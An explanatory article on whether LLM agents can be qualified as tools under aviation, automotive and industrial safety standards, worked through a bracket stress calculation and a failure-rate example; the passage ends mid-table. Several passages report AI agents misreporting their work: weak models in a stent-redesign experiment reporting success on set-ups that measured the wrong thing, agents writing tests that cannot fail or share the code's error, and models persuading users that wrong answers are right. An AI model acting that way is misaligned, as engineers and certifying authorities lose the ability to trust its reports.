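# Qualifying Language-Model Tools for Certified Safety-Critical Engineering

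## What tool qualification is, and what changes when an agent does the calculation

Tool qualification means showing that engineers can rely on a software tool for a stated use without fully checking its output by other means. It matters in industries such as aviation, railways, nuclear power and car making, where a product needs formal evidence of safety before it goes into service.

In aviation, for example, a manufacturer needs a type certificate before an aircraft type can enter service. The certificate confirms that the type meets the EU's safety and environmental requirements, according to *Aircraft certification*, a page by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The manufacturer has to prove compliance. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires the applicant to show compliance with every applicable requirement, tell the Federal Aviation Administration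 (FAA) how it showed this, and certify in a statement that it has complied. The authority therefore works largely from documents such as drawings, test reports and calculations.

Calculations make up much of the evidence used to certify an aircraft. The FAA's *Proof of Structure* (2014), an advisory circular on the strength of large aeroplanes, lets a manufacturer prove a structure by testing it or by analysis backed by tests. The FAA expects a large portion of the data to come from analysis because proof by test alone is impractical in most cases. For the software on board, the FAA asks in *AC 20-115D* (2017) for "life cycle data" (plans, requirements, reviews, test results) showing that the developer met each objective for software of that criticality.

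Computer programs now produce much of this evidence, and a faulty program can produce a document that looks exactly like a correct one. In *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of the two bodies that publish aviation's software standards, describes two ways a tool can fail. A tool can introduce an error into the product, as when a code generator turns a correct diagram into faulty source code. A tool can also fail to catch an existing error, as when a checking program passes faulty code that a person would have caught.

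Qualification guards against both, but the Forum's paper concludes that a tool doesn't need it if someone independently verifies the tool's output. The paper gives the example of compilers, which translate every line of an aircraft's software. Projects routinely leave them unqualified because testing of the finished software covers their output. Where a tool does replace a check, Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, a guide to aviation's tool standard, describes the aim of qualification as assurance that the tool is at least as dependable as the manual process it replaces.

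### Tool, model, product

Qualifying a tool, validating a model and certifying a product are different activities, though people outside the field often confuse them. An authority certifies a product, such as an aircraft type, and does not issue type certificates for programs. Validating a model means checking that its equations describe the physical part well enough for the purpose. Tool qualification applies to the program that does the work, in one particular use.

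A program can solve the equation for a bending beam correctly and still give a misleading result if the part does not behave like a beam. The FAA's circular accepts standard formulas as reliable where the load path through the structure is well defined and the engineer understands the formulas' limits. For complex modern structures, it accepts formulas and finite element models (which divide a part into many small pieces and solve for all of them together) only when full-scale tests have validated them. Work on the software cannot replace those tests. Even with a well-validated formula, a typing error in the program can still produce a wrong result.

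Tool qualification involves a similar distinction on a smaller scale, between verifying a tool and validating it. In Pothon's account, verification checks the tool against its written requirements, while validation checks that those requirements, and the tool's behaviour on the user's own machines, meet the actual need. Aviation's definition ties qualification to a specific airborne system, so a tool qualified for one project must be qualified again for the next.

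### A bracket that fails by ten per cent

A small example carries most of the argument. A bracket, fixed at one end, holds an actuator that pushes with a force of 4,000 N at a distance of 150 mm from the fixing. The bracket's cross-section is 20 mm wide and 30 mm deep. The force tries to bend the bracket at its root with a moment of

4,000 N × 150 mm = 600,000 N·mm.

The section modulus measures how well a cross-section resists bending. For a rectangle it equals the width times the square of the depth, divided by six:

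20 × 30² / 6 = 3,000 mm³.

Dividing the moment by the section modulus gives the highest bending stress, 200 MPa. The material's allowable stress is 270 MPa, and the required safety factor is 1.5. The margin of safety is the allowable stress divided by the product of applied stress and factor, minus one:

270 / (200 × 1.5) − 1 = −0.10.

A negative margin means the part fails. Without the factor, the same calculation gives 270 / 200 − 1 = +0.35, and the part appears to pass comfortably.

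This is an easy mistake to make, and the reason lies in the rule. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) applies the factor of 1.5 to the "limit load", roughly the highest load expected in service. If a load is already an "ultimate" load, meaning that someone has multiplied it up beforehand, the rule does not ask for the factor again. So +0.35 would be the correct answer if the 4,000 N were an ultimate load. It is a limit load, and one word in the load report separates the two results. (Whether the factor multiplies the force or the stress makes no difference here, because in this bracket the stress rises in proportion to the force.)

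There is a second output. Since the bracket cannot take 4,000 N with the required factor, the engineers decide to cap the actuator's force in its control software. The highest permitted force is the one that brings the margin to exactly zero:

270 × 3,000 / (1.5 × 150) = 3,600 N.

Without the factor, the calculation gives 5,400 N. The actuator normally delivers 4,000 N, so a cap at 5,400 N would never act in normal use, and the bracket would keep carrying a load it was not fit for.

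A tool can do harm in two ways. It can fail to reveal a weakness that the design already has, as the wrong margin does, or it can put a new error into the product, as the wrong cap does.

### What the agent does, and where it can go wrong

An LLM agent is a large language model working in a loop. The model writes a request to read a file or run a program, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. In *DUCTILE*, Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson (2026) tried using such an agent to prepare a new set of engine loads for a strength analysis at GKN Aerospace, a maker of jet engine components. The bracket needs the same kind of work, in five steps.

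The agent first reads the load report, where it can record a wrong number, unit or status, such as ultimate for limit. The GKN loads arrived with four changes from the previous delivery, and Pradas-Gómez and colleagues marked two of them as risks of *silent* error: imperial units in place of metric ones, and a correction factor of 1.04 that appeared in the task description but not in the data. Missing the correction factor would not stop an ordinary script, as a new file format would. The agent caught all four changes in each of ten runs. An agent can also misread dimensions. Wilke (2026), in *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling*, gave nine cooperating agents a single photograph of a steel shelf bracket, and they produced a full engineering report in 22 minutes for about a dollar. They read a 150 mm arm as 125 mm and also read the metal as too thin, which has the opposite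 effect on the margin. The shelf bracket failed with either the true or the misread dimensions. For the actuator bracket, however, reading the arm as 125 mm would change the result to a pass, with a margin of +0.08.

The agent next has to choose a method, and it can choose the wrong one. In one case from *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026), a GPT model simulating a heated fluid chose an approximation that holds only for small differences in density, and applied it across a temperature difference of 970 K. In *TPS-CalcBench* (2026), a set of test questions on heat shields for hypersonic vehicles, the error that graders tagged most often was choosing the wrong formula. For the bracket, an easy mistake would be to use the *plastic* section modulus, which assumes that the whole cross-section has yielded. Its formula divides by four instead of six, giving 4,500 mm³ and a stress of 133 MPa.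 With the factor of 1.5 properly applied, the margin is then +0.35, the same as with the ordinary modulus and no factor, so nobody could tell from the margin alone which mistake was made.

The agent then writes a script, which can omit the factor of 1.5 even if the plan mentions it. Agents test their own code, which helps, but an agent that misunderstands the problem will repeat the misunderstanding in its tests. If it mistakes 4,000 N for an ultimate load, it will write a test that expects +0.35, and the test will pass. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) studied 249 runs in which agents submitted incorrect finite element code. The agents' tests often checked too little, and in more than a quarter of the runs they shared an error with the code.

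The fourth step is to run the solver, if the part is complicated enough to need one. The classic error is in the set-up, where a mistake can let a simulation run to completion while solving the wrong problem. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows cases with a wrong boundary condition, source term or material coefficient, all of which converged without warning. If the agent's model clamps the first 30 mm of the bracket's arm, although the real bolts hold only the end, 120 mm remain free to bend and the margin becomes +0.125. When a run crashes, the agent's repair can also introduce errors. *Reliability by Architecture* (2026) warns that a correction can disrupt parts of the input that already worked. Even a sound run needs interpretation. The highest stress in Wilke's baseline simulation was 1,651 MPa, at the edge of a screw hole where the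 model held the bracket rigid. That peak was a by-product of the idealised rigid support, and the figure that mattered was the 480 MPa of ordinary bending stress at the corner.

Last, the agent writes the report. It can drop a minus sign, so that −0.10 becomes 0.10, or describe a check it never ran. More often, it will probably repeat a mistake from an earlier step in clear, well-organised prose. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) calls an error silent when the run finishes and the data look plausible but their physical meaning is corrupt. According to the paper, such an error can be caught only by inspecting the script itself. However, the people who approve the bracket will mostly be reading the report.

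Human engineers make every one of these mistakes too, but an agent brings more of the work inside the tool. With a conventional stress program, a person reads the load report, picks the method, prepares the input and writes up the result, while the program performs a fixed calculation. Nobody had to qualify that person's judgement because it was never part of the tool. When an agent does all five steps, that judgement becomes part of the tool.

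One response is to restore the old boundary. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues leave the engineering computations to verified conventional programs and use the model only to interpret documents, prepare data and call those programs. This removes a class of arithmetic errors and is surely better than having a language model generate the arithmetic as text. But the bracket calculation can still start from wrong inputs. If the model misclassifies 4,000 N as an ultimate load and sets the factor to 1.0, the program will return +0.35, which is the correct result for those inputs.

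### Draft or direct use

How much this matters depends on how the output is used. *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) sorts uses of language models into four levels of autonomy. At the lowest, "Assisted", the model improves an engineer's own work. At "Guided", it proposes actions and the engineer approves each one. At "Supervised", it does whole tasks while someone monitors it. At "Fully Automated", its output goes straight into use. The paper then classifies uses by both their level of autonomy and the harm a wrong output could do.

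The GKN agent produced drafts. One engineer there approved the agent's plan, let it finish, and then inspected the script and output files. Another asked for one step at a time and checked each before going on. Both kept responsibility for the result. If an agent drafts the bracket calculation and an engineer reworks it from the load report, the missing factor adds a few minutes of work. But an engineer who reads the +0.35, finds it plausible and signs has put the agent's result into direct use, even if the procedure calls it a draft.

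Agents can already work for long stretches without human intervention. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra redesign a magnesium stent, a small mesh tube that holds an artery open, by adjusting about 1,650 dimensions of its computer model. Using at most fifteen simulations, it cut the strain measure the researchers had chosen by 32 per cent, and no human intervened during the session. A separate script scored every design, and a person wrote the simulation set-up, because in a side experiment the weakest models had accepted set-ups that measured the wrong thing and had reported success.

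The bracket's two outputs may be treated differently because one is easier to observe. The margin appears in a report that somebody will at least open, while the force cap is a single number in a data file, with no working shown. *Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026) classifies uses of models in safety-critical engineering by the observability of the model's output, along with autonomy and impact.

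The two outputs also fall under different rules. The margin is evidence about a structure, so the FAA judges whether the analysis is reliable from the method, its limits and the tests behind it. The cap is part of the aircraft's software. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, it is a "parameter data item", which the Forum for Aeronautical Software lists with source code among the outputs through which a tool can introduce an error. An agent that writes 3,600 or 5,400 into the parameter file therefore needs qualification unless someone independently verifies the number. The required level of qualification rises with the criticality of the software. An engineer who spots the missing factor in the strength report and corrects the margin to −0.10 still has to find and correct the 5,400 in the parameter file.

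## How aviation decides whether a software tool must be qualified

Whether the bracket agent needs qualification depends on section 12.2 of DO-178C, a standard from 2011. A tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates a process that the standard requires, and nobody verifies its output as the standard prescribes. A companion document, DO-330, sets out how to qualify the tool. RTCA, an American standards body, publishes both documents, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same texts as ED-12C and ED-215. The FAA accepts them as a route to approval, though neither is law. In its circular, the FAA asks manufacturers who take that route to satisfy DO-330's objectives wherever they apply.

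The rule is older than DO-178C. The FAA (2003) quoted almost the same words from the previous edition, DO-178B, in an order to its certification staff. Kornecki (2007), in *Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems Handbook*, a guide written for the FAA, reproduces the three questions that the order attached to it:

1. Can the tool put an error into the airborne software, or fail to detect one that is already there?
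2. Will its output go without the verification described in section 6 of the standard?
3. Does the project use its output to meet one of the standard's objectives, or to replace one?

A tool must be qualified only if the answer to all three questions is yes. An engineer who asks a language model to explain an unfamiliar regulation isn't using the explanation to meet an objective, so the model needs no qualification. If an agent writes the bracket's force cap into a parameter file and nobody checks the number, all three answers are yes and the agent must be qualified.

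In *Dissimilar tools*, Pothon ties the exemption to verification under Section 6, which prescribes reviews, analyses and tests, so looking at the result is not enough. For a tool that searches for errors, the Forum for Aeronautical Software adds that the check must confirm the activity the tool took over. If a program reports no faults in 10,000 lines of code, reading the report verifies nothing, and someone has to search the code again. The exemption is therefore easy to use when a tool produces something people can inspect, such as a number, but nearly useless when the tool only reports that it found no problems.

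### Three criteria and five levels

Once a tool needs qualification, the rigour depends on what the tool does and how critical the software is. DO-178C grades software from level A, whose failure could be catastrophic, down to level D, which can contribute to no more than a minor failure. (A further level, E, covers software with no effect on safety.) The standard then sorts tools by three criteria, which LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*, a briefing from a vendor of testing tools, sets out as follows:

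- **Criterion 1:** the tool's output is part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error.
- **Criterion 2:** the tool automates a verification process and could miss an error, and the project also uses its output to justify dropping or reducing *other* verification, or development work that could affect the airborne software.
- **Criterion 3:** the tool could miss an error within its intended use, and the project claims nothing further from it.

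Together, criterion and software level give the tool qualification level (TQL), from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5.

| Criterion | Level A software | Level B software | Level C software | Level D software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: output flies | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2: replaces other work too | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3: could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

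The same program can fall under different criteria, depending on what the project claims from it. In Pothon's example, a checker that compares source code with a coding standard falls under criterion 3 as long as the project claims only that the code meets the standard. An analysis program that searches code for possible numerical overflows falls under criterion 2 if the project uses its results to justify leaving out the tests that would have provoked them. Pothon explains that DO-178C relies on several filters in a row to catch errors, and a project that leaves out tests in this way removes one of them.

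The table never assigns TQL-5 to criterion 1 tools, which matters a good deal for language models. A tool that writes into the product needs at least TQL-4, even for level D software, where a failure would be minor. A tool that only looks for errors needs just TQL-5, even for level A software, where a failure could be catastrophic. The tool's function can therefore matter more than the severity of a failure. An appendix to DO-330 discusses lowering a level by agreement with the authority, though Pothon was unsure that anyone would find it easier to apply than the note it replaced.

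### What DO-330 asks for

DO-330 divides the work between the tool's user, here the aircraft manufacturer or its supplier, and the tool's developer. The user is responsible for qualification, both legally and in practice. Tietz, Schoepf and colleagues (2021), in *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools*, assign full responsibility to the user, with the developer supplying supporting evidence.

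The user first tells the authority, in the plan for the aircraft's software, which tool it will use, at which level, and what credit it claims. It then writes the tool operational requirements, which define what the tool must do in this project. For the bracket agent, they might be: "From the load report, the material data and the geometry, calculate the highest force that leaves a margin of zero or more. Write nothing if the report does not specify whether a load is limit or ultimate."

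The developer then refines the operational requirements into detailed tool requirements, designs, codes and tests the tool against them, and at the demanding levels measures how much of the code the tests exercised. The tool requirements must describe every function the tool has, while the operational requirements need only cover the functions this user wants. The developer must identify any function outside the operational requirements and analyse whether it could disturb the output. The tool requirements must also list the ways the tool can fail and define its response, so that a failure does not lead to a wrong output. Code generators qualified under the older rules worked this way. A research report for the FAA lists, among the conditions for success, a requirement to generate no code at all after a failure such as an unknown parameter.

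The user then installs the finished tool on its own machines and validates it there, first by reviewing whether the operational requirements support the credit claimed, then by running the tool on representative cases. Both parties keep the tool and its records under configuration control so that they know which version produced which output. At every level, someone must check whether any of the tool's known problems undermines the intended use.

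According to Pothon, a project can reuse an earlier tool qualification without further work only if the tool version, its data, its operational requirements and its environment are the same and the new use doesn't need a higher qualification level. Moving the tool to a new workstation requires an analysis that the user can do alone. Changing the tool itself requires an analysis of what to verify again. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which borrows these rules as an analogy for AI governance, notes that the applicant must show that the old evidence still holds.

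How much of this programme applies depends on the level. TQL-1 has 76 objectives and TQL-5 has 14, by the Forum for Aeronautical Software's count. More importantly, TQL-1 requires the developer to open the tool's requirements, design, code and tests to scrutiny, roughly as if the tool were airborne software. At TQL-5, the user treats the tool as a black box. The user states what the tool must do, installs and tests it, controls its version and reviews its known problems, but needs no record of how it was built.

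That is why TQL-5 suits off-the-shelf tools. Vendors guard their designs, and Kornecki found only a handful of qualified development tools. Most were simple programs that companies had written for themselves and could test almost exhaustively. Kornecki judged that attempts to qualify off-the-shelf development tools would most likely fail unless the vendor disclosed the design. Checking a tool's output achieved the same result with less effort. The problem of undisclosed designs mostly disappears at TQL-5, where a vendor such as LDRA can sell test cases with expected results for customers to run on their own installations.

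DO-330 also has a procedure for commercial tools at the higher levels. These tools aren't designed to a customer's requirements, so the developer writes its own version of the operational requirements and verifies the tool against them. The customer adds what its project needs, possibly long after the tool was developed (RTCA, 2020). The developer must still provide the development evidence, or the customer must supply whatever is missing.

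### The agent that writes the force cap

Suppose the actuator's control software is level A, and the agent writes the bracket's force cap into the software's parameter file with no check on the number. The output becomes part of the airborne software, so criterion 1 applies and the agent needs TQL-1.

Nobody could supply that evidence for a large language model today. The tool requirements would have to describe everything the model can do, including unrelated functions such as translating poetry and writing tax advice. DO-330 lets a project qualify only some of a tool's functions if a protection mechanism stops the rest from affecting them, but a language model uses the same learned numbers for all its functions, so no such mechanism can separate them. A developer also could not trace those numbers to requirements the way developers trace lines of code.

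A second paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software quotes DO-330's rule on programs that developers use to make tools. If such a program could introduce an error into the tool, and nobody verifies what it produces, it needs the same qualification level as the tool. For a language model, the rule would seem to cover the training software, because nobody can review billions of trained parameters for correctness. The rule was written with code generators in mind, so this is an inference, but it is hard to see how an applicant would avoid it.

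If engineers fully verify the cap, the agent needs no qualification at any level, even though a language model produced it. What the engineers check the cap against then matters a good deal.

The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for certification engineers, explains that under DO-178C the software's high-level requirements should specify the structure of parameter data and, where applicable, the value of each element. Verification then has to show that the parameter file is correct and complete. If the requirement gives a cap of 3,600 N and the agent has written 5,400 in the file, comparing the two exposes the error. But if the figure in the requirement also came from the agent's calculation, both values are 5,400 and the reviewer passes the file.

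DO-178C does not close this gap by itself. Pothon notes that checking whether software requirements are the right ones lies outside the standard and belongs to wider system engineering. The force cap comes from a strength calculation that omitted the safety factor before any software requirement existed. To verify the cap well enough to protect the bracket, someone has to go back to the load report, establish that 4,000 N is a limit load, and work out the 3,600 N independently.

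Checking every value takes a few minutes for one bracket. For an agent that fills a file with several thousand values from several hundred calculations, it could take as long as doing the work by hand, and engineers would be under strong pressure to check only a sample. The agent would then again need qualification at TQL-1 for the values left unchecked. A qualified conventional program could do the checking instead.

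### Could a language model reach TQL-5?

TQL-5 is open only to tools that check, so the agent needs a different task. An engineer could write the force cap, and a language model could read the load report, the strength calculation and the parameter file, and flag any value that does not follow from the documents. If the project drops only the human review that previously did this, criterion 3 applies and the model needs TQL-5, even at level A. If the project also drops some later tests because the model found nothing wrong, criterion 2 applies and the level rises to TQL-4, which again requires a full description of the tool's functions.

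Qualifying a language model is easier at TQL-5 because no objective requires evidence of how its developer trained it or what its parameters mean. The user can write the operational requirements, provided they are specific. According to LDRA's briefing, they must be consistent, verifiable and detailed enough to match the activity the tool replaces. "Flags every force cap above the force that gives zero margin" would meet that standard, but "Reviews the load report for errors" would be too vague.

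Configuration control is harder but possible. A model on a supplier's servers may change without the user's knowledge, which would void the evidence. An applicant could instead run a model with published weights on its own machines and freeze it, together with the instructions it receives and the programs it can call. The applicant would then have to keep that version for the length of the project or repeat the analysis for each upgrade.

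Tests provide weaker evidence for a language model than for a conventional checker. To test a conventional checker, the user writes a few files that break a rule and a few that obey it. The program applies the same rule to every later file, so a modest set of tests provides substantial evidence. A language model has no such written rule. If it handles fifty load reports correctly, those results do not show what it will do if the fifty-first puts the word "ultimate" in a footnote. LDRA describes the purpose of the test suite as proving the absence of potential errors that could affect safety, and tests of a language model do not prove that.

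The review of known problems has the same difficulty. In the problem list for an ordinary tool, a vendor might warn that version 4.2 miscounts nested loops, and the user can avoid nested loops. But if the warning is that a language model sometimes misreads tables, the user doesn't know which tables to avoid. The user could restrict the tool to, say, load reports in one fixed template, but then a short conventional script could do the comparison and would be much easier to qualify.

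However, the model only has to be as dependable as the process it replaces, which here is a person reading documents, and people miss footnotes too. An applicant with good data on both could argue that the model misses fewer. Pothon also describes a way to build up credit gradually. The user qualifies a tool at TQL-5, keeps the human checks it might later replace, and records whether those checks ever find anything. If they never do, the user may propose dropping them. A frozen model used for years on similar documents could build such a record, although it would be unclear whether the record still applied to a new version.

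The TQL-5 objectives do not exclude language models. An applicant could assemble the qualification file for a narrow checking task, with a frozen model and a lot of test data. The authority might still find the tests insufficient, so an applicant would be wise to ask before paying for them.

### "Currently not feasible"

*Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (Seres, 2025) says on one slide that DO-330 qualification levels are "currently not feasible for LLMs". The talk comes from the European space industry, which develops software under its own standards but also refers to the aviation ones. Péter Seres, head of product development at the German company Astra Labs, gave it on 23 September 2025. The programme of the European Space Agency (ESA)'s *Software Product Assurance Conference 2025* (2025) lists it as "Software process assurance with AI Tools". The statement is a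 supplier's judgement, which neither ESA nor an aviation authority such as EASA necessarily shares.

The slide does not identify which of DO-330's objectives a language model would fail. The surrounding slides list general risks, which matter at different levels. One is that language models remain black boxes, and existing methods can at best explain individual predictions. This is a serious objection at TQL-1 to TQL-4, where the developer has to describe the tool's functions and show that the tool meets its requirements. It matters little at TQL-5, where tools are normally treated as black boxes.

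A language model might also write tests that cannot fail. Seres gives the example of a unit test for a function that converts a sensor reading into a temperature. The test gets its expected value by calling the same function, so it passes even if the temperature is wrong. Pothon lists tools that write test procedures as an example of criterion 3, and a tool that writes tests like this one fails at the one thing TQL-5 is supposed to establish. Seres adds that models can lose track of key information in a very long input and are good at persuading users that a wrong answer is right.

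Astra Labs has mixed commercial interests here. The company promotes its own product, which uses language models to check project documents. Seres proposes leaving the models unqualified, marking everything they generate, and tracking whether a person has reviewed it. Customers need some such system if qualification is out of reach. Still, the proposal simply applies section 12.2's exemption for verified output, and the judgement that qualification is "not feasible" holds up well for tools that write into the product. The slides do not fully support that judgement for a narrow checking tool at TQL-5, and better models since 2025 may have weakened the case for it there. Better models have not made qualification more feasible at TQL-1, because a more capable model does not come with better design records.

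### Does the tool have to give the same answer twice?

People in the field often say a language model cannot qualify because the tool must be deterministic. This rule comes from DO-178B (1992), which allowed only deterministic tools to be qualified and defined them as tools that produce the same output for the same input in the same environment. An agent that returns 3,600 N on one run and 5,400 N on another from the same load report fails that requirement.

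The FAA soon found the definition too strict. Its 2003 order, in a passage quoted in the research report for the FAA, gave the example of a diagram editor whose output depends partly on the sequence of entries in an internal table. The user can't control how that sequence varies, but the output can be correct every time. The FAA therefore accepted a tool as deterministic if the applicant could show that all possible variations of its output from a given input were correct. However, a tool that affects the final executable program on board still had to meet the strict definition.

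This looser reading would help an agent less than it seems to. Ten differently worded strength reports that all give a margin of −0.10 are harmless variation, but the applicant would have to show in advance that every report the agent could write from those inputs is correct, and the number of possible reports is practically endless. Checking the one report the agent did write is easier, but that is output verification, which removes the need for qualification. The force cap goes on board as data, so the strict rule would probably have applied to it anyway.

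The looser reading no longer stands as an FAA order. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018) replaced the old order and dropped its chapter on tools, along with eleven others, because newer circulars covered the topics or the FAA had removed them. It is less clear whether the original sentence on determinism survives. According to the FAA's comparison of the two editions, DO-178C reworded section 12.2, replaced the old categories of "development" and "verification" tools with the three criteria, and moved the detail to DO-330. The comparison's entries on tool qualification do not mention determinism, so they do not show whether the sentence was kept. The DO-330 user objectives that Pothon lists do not include determinism by name either. A project that depends on the point should settle it with the authority, using the text of DO-178C and DO-330.

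The 1992 sentence can still apply to new projects in another way. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* lets companies with established DO-178B processes keep using them for new software under certain conditions, and it expressly includes their tool qualification processes.

Engineers also have practical reasons to want repeatable tools, whatever the rule requires. Ten years after DO-178C, Tietz and colleagues still considered determinism a prerequisite for qualifiable software, because testers cannot cover every part of a program unless they can make it execute each part. A passed test is also weaker evidence about later runs if the program may behave differently in them.

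A repeatable tool can still be wrong. An operator can remove much of the variation in a language model's output by fixing its settings and hardware. But if the model has misread the bracket's 4,000 N as an ultimate load, it will then write 5,400 N into the parameter file every time and still meet the 1992 definition.

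## How automotive, industrial and railway standards classify tools

Carmakers follow ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. As in aviation, a tool needs no qualification if other work in the project would catch its errors. This is a yes-or-no question under DO-178C, but clause 11 of ISO 26262's part 8 requires the user to grade the chance of catching an error on a three-step scale.

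The user first rates the *tool impact* of one particular use of the tool. *Determining Potential Errors in Tool Chains*, by Wildmoser, Philipps and Slotosch, assigns TI2 if the tool could introduce a safety-related fault or miss one, and TI1 if it could do neither. These are the same two dangers as in aviation.

The user then rates *tool error detection*, which is the confidence that something in the project will prevent a wrong output or catch it. TD1 means high confidence, TD2 medium and TD3 low. The two ratings together give the tool confidence level (TCL):

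| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

The name "tool confidence level" (TCL) is a little misleading, because a higher level means the user still has to establish more confidence in the tool. Tools at TCL2 and TCL3 must be qualified, while those at TCL1 need no qualification, according to a guide to the standard by the chip maker Analog Devices.

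The same program can have different impact levels in different projects. *Renesas FuSa Support for Automotive (4)* (Guo, 2022) gives the example of a simulator that runs a neural network before engineers test it on the real hardware. The simulator's impact is TI1 if engineers use it only for a quick sanity check, but TI2 if it replaces some of the hardware tests.

Wildmoser and colleagues consider a program that packs finished files into an archive for release. The program could corrupt a file that goes into the car, so its impact is TI2. But the team can detect the corruption by unpacking the archive and comparing every file with the original.

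### The four qualification methods

At TCL2 or TCL3 the user chooses one or more of four methods. How strongly ISO 26262 recommends each depends on the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A, the least demanding, to D. TASKING, a vendor of compilers, sets out the recommendations as follows, where "++" means highly recommended and "+" recommended:

| Method | ASIL A and B | ASIL C, TCL2 | ASIL C, TCL3 | ASIL D |
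|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increased confidence from use | ++ | ++ | + | + |
| Evaluation of the tool's development process | ++ | ++ | + | + |
| Validation of the tool | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Development to a safety standard | + | + | ++ | ++ |

The difference between TCL2 and TCL3 changes the recommendations only at ASIL C. At the other levels, the two are treated alike.

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 predates LLM agents, so its methods have to be applied to them by analogy. A language-model supplier could help most with validation. The user has to write the requirements and tests, because only the user knows the exact task, but the supplier can keep one version of the model available and document its limits. *LLVM in the Automotive Industry* (Urribarri, 2025) lists what a tool's documentation should contain, including intended uses, configuration options, known issues with workarounds, and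 behaviour under abnormal conditions. The last item is difficult for a language model, which may still produce a number when given an unreadable data sheet, whereas a compiler normally stops with an error message when given invalid code.

The supplier could also support at least a partial evaluation of its development process. An assessor could examine how the company controls versions, tests releases and handles reported faults. That would give some reassurance about the company, but it wouldn't show how often the model misreads a data sheet.

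Confidence from use is harder to support. Analog Devices describes it as an argument that the tool has already served the same purpose in comparable use cases. A popular model has many users, but few of them do safety analysis, and the supplier seldom learns which answers were wrong. A carmaker that kept to one fixed version and recorded every error could build a better case than the supplier.

Developing a language model itself to a safety standard seems infeasible. According to a footnote in ISO 26262, reproduced by the certification company TÜV SÜD, no safety standard fully applies to tool development, and the developer may select a relevant subset of requirements. This helps compiler makers, who have a specification and a design to show. It could also help with the ordinary code around a language model, such as the program that passes its requests to a solver. But the model's trained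 parameters would still have no written design.

Validation is the qualification method an LLM agent can most readily use, and ISO 26262 recommends it most strongly at the highest integrity level. In principle, an agent could therefore qualify for ASIL D work through tests alone, whereas aviation's TQL-1 would also require records of its design. The hard part would be getting an assessor to accept that the tests were sufficient.

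### One list of failure rates, checked in two ways

Suppose an agent calculates failure rates for the 200 components in a car's brake control unit. Engineers usually express such rates in FIT, or failures per billion hours of operation. For each component, the agent finds a base rate in a reliability handbook and adjusts it for the operating temperature. The safety analysis then adds up the rates of the dangerous failures, which the project limits to a total of 10 FIT.

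One transistor sits beside the motor and runs at 90 °C. The agent takes 40 °C from the wrong row of the temperature report and calculates 1 FIT for this transistor instead of 5. The unit's total comes to 8 FIT, which appears to meet its limit, but the correct total is 12 FIT and the unit needs a redesign. The agent's mistake would leave this weakness undetected, so the impact is TI2 even though the agent has written nothing into the car.

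In a full independent recalculation, a second engineer works out all 200 rates from the handbook and the temperature report without seeing the agent's figures. A short script then flags every difference, including the 1 FIT that should be 5. The team can reasonably claim TD1, which gives TCL1, so the agent needs no qualification.

With a spot check, the engineer recalculates 20 of the 200 rates, chosen at random. If the transistor is the only error, the sample will miss it nine times out of ten. The spot check is therefore rated TD3, which gives TCL3, so the team has to qualify the agent. The agent and its output are the same in both cases, so only the detection rating has changed the result.

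Even recalculating every rate may not justify TD1. If the second engineer copies the temperatures from a list that the agent prepared, both calculations will use 40 °C and give 1 FIT. The recalculation would still catch arithmetic errors but not misread temperatures. Wildmoser and colleagues keep such errors separate by listing each potential failure and assigning checks to each one. In this example, arithmetic errors would get TD1 and misread temperatures TD3, so the team could not justify TCL1 for the whole task.

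Many real checks fall in between. An engineer might compare all 200 rates with those from the previous car and investigate any large change. This would catch the transistor if the old unit had the same part in the same place, but not if the part were new. One team might rate this check TD2 and another TD3. The choice would not affect the recommended methods at ASIL D. At ASIL C, confidence from use would be highly recommended under TD2, while validation would be favoured under TD3.

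ISO 26262 sets no percentage for "high" confidence, so the rating is a judgement and can vary, as Guo's article shows. Guo gives a TD3 rating to a program that trains image-recognition networks when the developers use 500 images for training and 500 for testing, then raises the rating to TD1 for "a much larger number" without saying how many. Yet earlier in the article, Guo argues that engineers should choose TD3 because they can hardly judge whether such a network is correct by inspecting it or watching it work.

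Wildmoser and colleagues warn that an unsystematic evaluation depends largely on the analyst's experience and "biased view". A TD1 rating also saves the cost of qualification, which creates a financial incentive to be generous. The user has to defend the rating to an assessor, and a description of the check is a weak defence. It would be more convincing to plant known errors in a copy of the agent's output and count how many the check finds, provided the planted errors resemble the ones the agent makes.

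### The T classes in industry and on the railways

ISO 26262 is the automotive adaptation of IEC 61508, a general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in industry. The current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, classifies tools by what their output can affect (part 3, clause 7.4.4). Unlike ISO 26262, it has no separate rating for error detection. EL-Sayed (2024) explains the three classes in *IEC 61508*, a talk for the certification company UL Solutions. The main duties below come from that talk and an assessor's checklist from The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group.

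| Class | What the tool can do | Examples | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Cannot contribute, even indirectly, to the executable code or its data | Text editor, requirements tool | Justify the choice of tool |
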